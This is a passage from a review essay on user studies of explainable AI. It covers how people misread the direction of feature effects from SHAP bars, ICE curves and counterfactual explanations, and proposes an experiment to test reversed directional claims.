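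The interviews covered only nine people and measured what they believed about direction, but not how confident they were. People who are asked "higher or lower?" may pick one even if they suspect that the chart doesn't contain the answer. The participants could reason about direction when they had the right information, because all nine read it correctly from the ICE curves. However, all nine also misread those curves by judging a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its curve and by assuming that the curves would hold for other applicants.

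### Which way to change a loan application

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) tested direction on a larger sample of 400 French adults. The participants imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation. The others got a table of points for a simple scoring model, a chart of signed Shapley bars, or two counterfactual sentences.

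Participants first rated from 1 to 7 whether they had the means to change their application and get the loan. Later they chose whether to ask for €3,500 or €1,000 and whether to repay over 40 months or 8. They also answered two questions about whether their instalment rate and years of employment had helped or hurt their application. They could answer "I don't know" to any test question.

| Explanation | Felt able to get the loan (1 to 7) | Right about what to change (out of 2) | Right about what helped or hurt (out of 2) |
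|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| Points table | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Shapley bars | 4.46 | 0.55 | 1.52 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

People shown Shapley bars were the best at saying what had helped or hurt them, so they could read the chart. But they did no better than people with no explanation at choosing which way to change the loan (p = 0.6), even though they felt more able to get the loan (p < 0.01). John-Mathews concludes that people wrongly perceive Shapley explanations as actionable. The false impression was modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale.

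The scores don't show that the bars pushed people in the wrong direction. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both count as zero, and the group with bars scored no lower than the group without. There was also little room to score lower, because one of the right answers defies common sense. In the points table, a loan of €1,000 to €2,000 earns 43 points, €3,000 to €4,000 earns 52, and €4,000 to €5,000 earns 37, so asking for more raises the score up to a point and then lowers it. The case comes from the German Credit data, where Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar refused applicant.

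Inattention probably lowered the scores too. People who had just read the counterfactual sentences, which stated both answers outright, averaged only 1.05 out of 2. Some of the people shown Shapley bars presumably also ignored the chart.

### Directions that readers supply themselves

People also infer directions from charts that have no signs. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each saw four explanations of invented disease-risk predictions: a feature importance chart, a map of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual explanation and the model itself. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, both simple enough for the researchers to be sure the explanations were accurate.

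For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only one of the two could be judged from the explanation. The importance chart had a bar for each feature's overall importance in the model, but did not show whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. Its unanswerable statement was a claim about direction, for example that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk.

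On the answerable statements, people were right 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the importance chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. On the unanswerable ones, they did best with the counterfactual, at 39%. The study's regression coefficients imply about 20% for the importance chart, so around four people in five judged a directional claim true or false from a chart with no information about direction.

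They can't have taken the direction from a sign, because there was none. They most likely relied on general knowledge, since most people have heard that a high BMI is bad for health. People may do the same with signed charts. Someone who looks at a bar for BMI and says that losing weight would lower the risk may not have used the sign. An experiment could test this by giving the same feature a positive bar for some people and a negative bar for others, then checking whether their advice changes. None of the studies described here did this.

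The researchers conclude that people most readily over-interpret the explanations they easily understand. The importance chart and the map fit this pattern, but the four unanswerable statements were about different things. Those for the counterfactual and the map, for instance, were about which features mattered most. People may find a directional claim about BMI more tempting than a claim about importance, whatever chart comes with it.

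For *EUCA*, a study of explanation designs, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople in the Vancouver area and asked them to choose and sort cards with sample explanations for four invented tasks, including predicting diabetes risk and house prices. All of them found the attribution cards intuitive. Some assumed that the features caused the outcome, or that each feature acted independently of the others, usually when they were looking for a way to improve the outcome.

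One participant saw that body weight mattered more than exercise and decided to change her diet first and go to the gym later. Another, comparing blood sugar with calorie intake, said "I would rather just focus on blood sugar", as if the two were unrelated. These participants used the chart to choose which feature to change, but they already had a view about the direction.

Jin and colleagues advise designers to warn users that changing an important feature may not change the real outcome. That warning doesn't cover the possibility that the model's own score may move in the opposite direction from the one the explanation gives.

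The *EUCA* study recorded perceptions and preferences, and Jin and colleagues don't say how many people made the causal assumption. The cards held placeholder content instead of output from a real model, so they could not check anyone's belief about direction. Participants also liked cards that plotted the outcome against a single feature, and used them for what-if reasoning. One participant correctly, and fairly subtly, read the flat part of a curve for exercise as meaning that exercising more would help less there.

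### Confidence in a misreading

In the 200-person study, Xuan and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among those who judged the importance chart, people who answered "true" or "false" to the directional claim were significantly more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't tell (t = −4.02, p < 0.001). On the answerable statement, by contrast, people who were right were more confident. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a reader has gone beyond what the chart shows.

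Participants who understood the charts better, as measured by how many answerable statements they got right, were not significantly better at spotting the unanswerable ones. More educated participants did somewhat better at both.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions in which professional analysts used AI systems with Shapley explanations. The explanations consistently raised the analysts' confidence but did not improve their performance. This doesn't show that the analysts misread the direction of a feature's effect, since people can become overconfident for many reasons.

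### Attempts to correct the misreading

After the interviews about single explanations, Xuan and colleagues showed the nine participants all three explanations of Alex's score together on a dashboard. The dashboard contained the answer to every question, and its ICE curves showed direction. Participants tended to use one favourite explanation for everything. They took the others as confirmation if they seemed to agree and ignored them if they didn't. One participant dismissed the SHAP chart because they couldn't make sense of "what the decrease and increase are for".

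Participants then asked a chatbot questions and received a suitable explanation for each, but misunderstandings often persisted here too. The chatbot answered the new question but never explained why the earlier chart could not have answered it. The published examples from both stages mostly concern people who misjudged which features were important, so they are weaker evidence that someone who has read a direction into a SHAP bar will keep believing it after seeing an ICE curve.

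The researchers therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that first checks whether the chart on the screen can answer the user's question. If the chart can't, the chatbot says why and provides an explanation that can. For example, someone who asks whether a higher on-time payment rate would raise the score should learn that the SHAP chart describes only the current score, and then see how the score changes with that rate.

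They tested it online with 316 people, in six groups of 51 to 54. Three groups saw SHAP charts and three saw ICE curves. For each chart type, one group got only the chart with a short note, another also used a chatbot that only explained the chart's limits, and the third used the full Navigator. Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The options always included "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten questions.

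| Group | SHAP, answerable questions | SHAP, unanswerable questions | ICE, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and short note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| With a chatbot that explained the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| With the full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Explaining the limits of the SHAP chart raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 21 percentage points, and supplying the missing explanation added another 16. Both differences are statistically significant. Scores on the answerable questions also rose, so the improvement doesn't come from ticking "cannot tell" indiscriminately, which would have lowered those scores.

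People given only the SHAP chart showed almost no ability to recognise its limits. They answered 28.7% of the unanswerable questions correctly, when random guessing would have scored about 28%. They did much better on the answerable questions, so they were evidently trying.

The study does not report results for direction separately. Of the six unanswerable questions about a SHAP chart, two were about direction, two about what the applicant could change, and two about whether a feature was the most important for all applicants. People recognised the six questions as unanswerable 28.7% of the time on average, so the rate for the direction questions alone could be anywhere from 0% to 86%. The questions about what to change are only a partial substitute for the direction questions. In the published example, every option except "cannot tell" was an increase in some feature, so a person could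 choose a feature without taking any direction from the chart.

The training also resembled the test. Chatbot users were instructed to find out what the chart could and couldn't show, and one suggested question was whether improving the applicant's on-time payment rate would increase the score. The chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice and extra time. The test followed immediately, so the result doesn't show how long the correction lasts.

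The correct answer was always "cannot tell", so the study measured whether people recognised a chart's limits, not whether they ended up knowing the right direction or how confident they were. The Navigator is also an imperfect source of the missing information, as it chose the appropriate tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions.

### How far a better display can help

A defender of SHAP can reply that the attributions are correct but designers present them badly. The online study partly supports this. The SHAP values were the same in all three groups, but people who had heard about the chart's limits recognised many more of the unanswerable questions.

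The wording in some displays also makes this mistake easy to make. In the legend of John-Mathews's experiment, a red bar meant that the variable "decreases the chances of approval". A reader could easily take this as a statement about the variable in general and conclude that more of it is worse. "Your current value lowered your score compared with the average applicant" would be closer to what SHAP measures. None of these studies compared the two wordings.

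A printed warning would be simpler than a chatbot. The Navigator's notes on the SHAP chart include a suitable one, that the chart "does not predict what happens if you change your factors". Xuan and colleagues tested explanations of the limits only as replies in a conversation, so a fixed line under the chart might help less. In the 200-person paper, they doubted that disclaimers would be enough, because nobody could list everything a chart leaves unspecified. That objection is weaker for a warning about direction alone, which needs only one sentence.

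Designers who rely on ratings may remove such a sentence, because people in the online study rated the SHAP chart as significantly less detailed after hearing about its limits, though the chart had not changed. Opinions of a display are also a weak guide to how people read it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under European data protection law, one participant thought SHAP explanations helped people understand the model, while two others called them "possible cognitively misleading". Several found the plot confusing. These ratings and comments don't show which direction anyone would have inferred from the display.

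A single SHAP value doesn't show which way changing the feature would move the score, and a caption can't make it do so. The applicants at 40% and 60% credit use have the same SHAP value. A good warning would stop them from guessing, but they still wouldn't know what to do. This may be why the full Navigator did better than the chatbot that only explained the limits. The Navigator could draw an ICE curve or rerun the model with a changed feature to add information the attribution lacked.

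Showing the SHAP values of many people at once can reveal a direction if the model's score is a sum of separate curves, one per feature. The loan model meets this condition because it has only one feature. A plot of SHAP values against credit use reproduces the model's U-shape exactly, and the applicant at 5% could see that she is on the side where using more credit lowers the risk.

The same plot can mislead when features interact. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give an example from a model of heart disease. Increasing only one patient's age lowers the predicted risk. But among similar patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the model gives older patients a higher risk. Changing the patient's age also alters the contributions of other features,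 which the plot for age doesn't include.

They propose that whoever provides an explanation should also state which readings of it are valid. To make their card for SHAP, they take the 50 most similar cases, vary one feature in each, rerun the model, and draw two lines around the SHAP plot to show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes if the lines are close together, but the reader should not infer a direction from it if they are far apart.

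The arguments for these cards are mathematical and legal, and are not based on a test with readers. A doctor could misread the lines as easily as the bars. But the lines come from rerunning the model with the feature changed, so the doctor can check a directional claim against them.

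## Studies of people acting on right and wrong explanations

Misreading the direction in a chart harms people only if they act on it. In a few experiments, researchers have measured how well participants did when they used explanations to edit a text, choose courses or identify a bird. These studies provide only indirect evidence about reversed claims, because none of them gave some participants the correct direction and others the opposite one.

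### Editing reviews to lower a model's confidence

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, came closest to testing direction. They asked 173 online workers to edit hotel reviews so that a model would become less confident in classifying them as genuine or fake. The models were almost 90% accurate at this task, compared with about 60% for people.

For each review, participants guessed the model's verdict, saw the answer, and then had three minutes to edit the text without changing what it said about the stay. They could turn "My husband and I" into "We", for example, but could not add a complaint about the staff. The model's confidence updated on the screen as they worked. Each participant edited 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. All groups except the controls saw highlights on the words that an explanation method rated as important, but only during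 training.

A highlighted word is easier to act on than a figure for credit use. In a linear model, a word's weight reflects the difference in score between a review that contains the word and one that doesn't, and an editor who deletes the word makes that change. If "family" has a positive weight for "fake", deleting it will almost always lower the review's "fake" score. An applicant could raise or lower their credit use, so they also need to know which direction would help.

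The groups had about 25 people each. Falls in confidence are in percentage points.

| Model | Explanation during training | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test | Verdicts flipped, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | its own weights | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | none | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
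| BERT | weights of a linear imitation | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | the same weights and a list of cue words | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The linear model's weights helped a great deal while people could see them. In the test, the advantage shrank to about 3 points. Arora and colleagues call this significant at the 5% level, but their 95% interval (−0.2 to 6.0) includes zero, so the lasting benefit is uncertain.

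BERT, an early neural language model, has no such weights to show, so the researchers trained a linear model to imitate its predictions on 13,700 other reviews. They then highlighted words according to the linear model's weights. One group also saw the 20 words most strongly associated with each prediction. In the test, this group lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the control group did (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). The group that saw only the highlights lowered it by 5.0 points more than the control group, and the interval included zero. The clear improvement therefore depended on the word list, which gave people general rules they could apply to new reviews.

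LIME did not help even when its highlights were on the screen, although people followed them closely. In the LIME group, 67% of the first words people replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with 43% to 51% for the other methods. This group did slightly worse in the test than participants without explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The published averages don't show how many edits raised the model's confidence, so LIME may have given wrong directions or just picked words that hardly mattered.

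### Choosing courses after a rejection

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) studied people planning a second application. Participants played a career counsellor whose students had been turned down for internships. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters, each adding one star, and the researchers then ran the model on the improved record. Participants earned a larger bonus if the student was accepted sooner.

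In three experiments with about 100 people each, the researchers compared reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order, with other explanations. Every explanation was correct. In half or a third of the tasks, the timetable meant that following the explanation literally took three semesters, although a different choice of courses would have succeeded in two.

| Explanation | Accepted | Accepted with reason codes | Semesters, awkward timetable | Semesters with reason codes |
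|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 77.2% | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Bars showing the weight of each skill | 81.0% | 79.2% | 2.62 | 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 72.3% | 2.95 | 2.36 |

Most people who saw a counterfactual copied it, even when this meant the student lost a semester. About three quarters said they preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, often because they liked having exact numbers. People might follow an exact instruction just as readily if it pointed the wrong way, but this experiment could not test that because all four skills had positive weights, so no course could lower a student's score.

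### Wrong explanations with right advice

Researchers who deliberately give people wrong explanations usually pair them with a separate recommendation. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o supplied classifications that were always correct, but some of its explanations wrongly described features of a different style.

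The researchers divided participants into four groups of 40. Each person classified twelve buildings with whatever support their group received, then six more alone, and finally described the three styles in their own words.

| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Classification only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
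| Classification and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Classification and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call the harm a misinformation effect, after the finding in psychology that wrong information can distort a person's memory of an event. They write in their abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but in their planned test the difference between 63.3% and 72.5% was not significant (p = 0.085). People who saw wrong explanations were significantly less accurate while they had support than those who saw correct ones (p = 0.021), and they later described the styles significantly less well than people who had seen only classifications (p = 0.046).

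On the classification task, people given wrong explanations did about as well as people given none. However, participants could do well by copying the classification they were shown and ignoring the explanation. A refused applicant who reads "using less credit would lower your risk" has no correct recommendation to copy, so a wrong direction could do more harm than these results suggest.

Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, found a larger effect among people who knew little about the subject. They asked 136 people to identify twelve birds, first alone and then with a model's answer and explanation. The model was right about half of the birds. Half of the explanations for its right answers were incorrect, as were half of those for its wrong answers. Some participants saw written descriptions, and others saw three supposedly similar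 photographs. Among the 53 non-experts, final accuracy was 49% with correct photographs and 37% with incorrect ones, compared with 49% and 43% for written descriptions.

Explanations can also be partly right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of an artificial signal, with a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined how an AI classified it. The highlight overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more classifications without feedback. The 70% and 55% groups did worse than the 100% group, but the 55% group did no worse than the 70% group. The comparison between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance.

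These percentages can't be converted into reversal rates. A highlight with 55% overlap still shows part of the right place, but a directional claim about a single step is either "more" or "less". If a random half of these claims are reversed, they carry no information about direction. If all of them are reversed, a person who gets feedback could learn to act on the opposite of each claim, and would then do as well as someone with correct claims.

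### Genuine attributions that did worse than random ones

A correct explanation can still lead to worse decisions. For *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) recruited 796 people to compare pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Participants saw a bar chart of each model's attributions and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. The New York model was always the right answer because the researchers tested both models on New York listings.

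The attributions came from SHAP, from one of two kinds of linear model, or from a random number generator. One dataset had 19 numeric features, and the other added eight more features, most of them yes-or-no categories.

| Attributions | Right choices, 19 features | Right choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
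| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, people did worse when given the real weights of a ridge regression, a linear model fitted with a penalty on large weights, than when given made-up numbers. The weights were the model itself, so the explanation could not have been inaccurate.

Dinu and colleagues suggest that people who saw random bars chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples. The ridge weights may have distracted people from this clue, though the experiment didn't test that. The result is a good reason to include a group with no real explanation in any study of harm. It is weak evidence about direction, because participants chose between models and never changed a feature.

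### What "direction" means in research on counterfactuals

In the title of Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer's *For Better or Worse* (2023), "directionality" refers to whether a counterfactual describes a better outcome than the actual one (upward) or a worse one (downward). For the applicant at 5%, an upward counterfactual is "at 7% the lender would have approved you", and a downward one is "at 3% your risk would have been even higher". Both are true, and both imply that she should use more credit, so the study concerns a different question from whether an explanation gives the wrong direction.

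One study gave 161 people upward counterfactuals, downward ones, a mixture or no explanation, and asked them to work out how an automated system behaved. The task was a game, and performance was the number of aliens participants generated per round, according to AIhub's interview with Kuhl, *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023). People given upward counterfactuals did best, and those given a mixture did better than those given downward counterfactuals or none. The upward group also knew more about the system afterwards than the downward group.

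This suggests that a lender that knows which way a feature moves the score should tell applicants what would help them instead of what would make things worse. It doesn't show what happens when the stated direction is wrong.

### An experiment on reversed claims

No experiment described here varies only whether the stated direction is right and then measures the harm to people who follow it. In their review of earlier work, Baer and colleagues list three experiments that varied the correctness of explanations in tasks involving birds, buildings and logic puzzles, but none concerned the direction of a feature's effect. An experiment that isolates direction may exist elsewhere, and one would be fairly easy to run.

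Each participant would receive a refused loan application and could change its features before resubmitting it. The researchers would show each person, at random, a correct claim about how a feature affects the risk score, a reversed claim, or a statement that named the feature without a direction. Everything else, including the model, the applicant and the length of the text, would be identical. The researchers would then rerun the model on the resubmitted application and record the decision and the change in the risk score.

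The group with no stated direction matters because people given correct claims could do better than people given reversed ones even if the reversed claims did no harm. In the study of buildings, for example, people given wrong explanations were less accurate than people given correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than people given none.

Suppose everyone receives the application of the woman whose credit use is 5% and must raise or lower that use by two percentage points. The shares below are invented, and the changes in risk come from the U-shaped loan model.

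| Statement about credit use | People who lower it | Average change in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| "Credit use was a main reason for refusal" | 70% | +1.2 |
| "Using less would lower your risk" (reversed) | 90% | +2.4 |
| "Using more would lower your risk" (correct) | 20% | −1.7 |

In this example, the reversed claim adds only 1.2 points of risk compared with giving no direction, because most people already guess the wrong direction from common sense. Compared with the correct claim, it adds about 4 points. A study without a neutral statement would report the larger number and could not determine how much of it was harm from the reversed claim.

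The experiment should also include applicants like the one at 95%, for whom the model matches common sense. A reversed claim would then imply that people should borrow more, and many might not believe it. Invented features with meaningless names would show how people respond when they have no expectations.

If each person made one decision, a study would need about 60 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 70% to 90% in the share who move the wrong way, at the usual 5% significance level. For an increase from 70% to 80%, it would need nearly 300 per group. The studies of reviews and buildings had about 25 and 40 people per group, which would be too few to detect either increase this reliably.

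The course-planning task of Upadhyay and colleagues would be a good starting point, since they already pay participants for a better outcome and rerun the model on the participants' choices. The model would need at least one feature that can lower an applicant's score when it increases, and participants would need to be able to raise or lower that feature. Researchers should also tell participants afterwards which claims were false.

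### What limits or increases the harm

Prior knowledge helped people resist incorrect explanations in the bird study. The 83 experts were more accurate than the model alone even when its explanations were incorrect, while non-experts did worse than the model. But explanations could still mislead experts. Photographs counted as correct when they matched the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. When the model was wrong and the expert had initially been right, experts kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect and only 29% if they were correct, so a consistent set of photographs could make a wrong answer more convincing.

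People may also fall back on intuition when an explanation looks dubious. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants generally favoured their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI. For the applicant at 5%, however, intuition would probably make things worse, because it agrees with the reversed claim. Reversed claims seem likely to do the most harm when they sound like common sense, but none of these studies tested this.

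Feedback and the chance to try a change should both limit the harm from a wrong explanation. In the review-editing study, participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and saw the model's confidence after each one, so anyone who deleted the wrong word could put it back. This may be why people shown LIME's unhelpful highlights didn't clearly do worse than people shown none, but this is a conjecture because every group had the same feedback.

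The feedback has to include the score. If the applicant at 5% lowers her credit use to 3% and reapplies, she is refused again, just as she would expect if her risk had fallen but not by enough. She may conclude that she needs to lower her credit use further. A tool that showed her risk rising from 52% to 55% would reveal the mistake before she had paid off any debt.

People who get only one high-stakes attempt can't test an explanation and then adjust. The counsellors in the course-planning study made each plan once and didn't learn how many students had been accepted until after the last task. Most of those who saw a counterfactual copied it. Perhaps they would have experimented more if they had seen each result immediately, but no group in the study did. A real applicant may wait months between applications, and other features will have changed by then, so even if she sees her score, she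 might not be able to tell which change lowered it.
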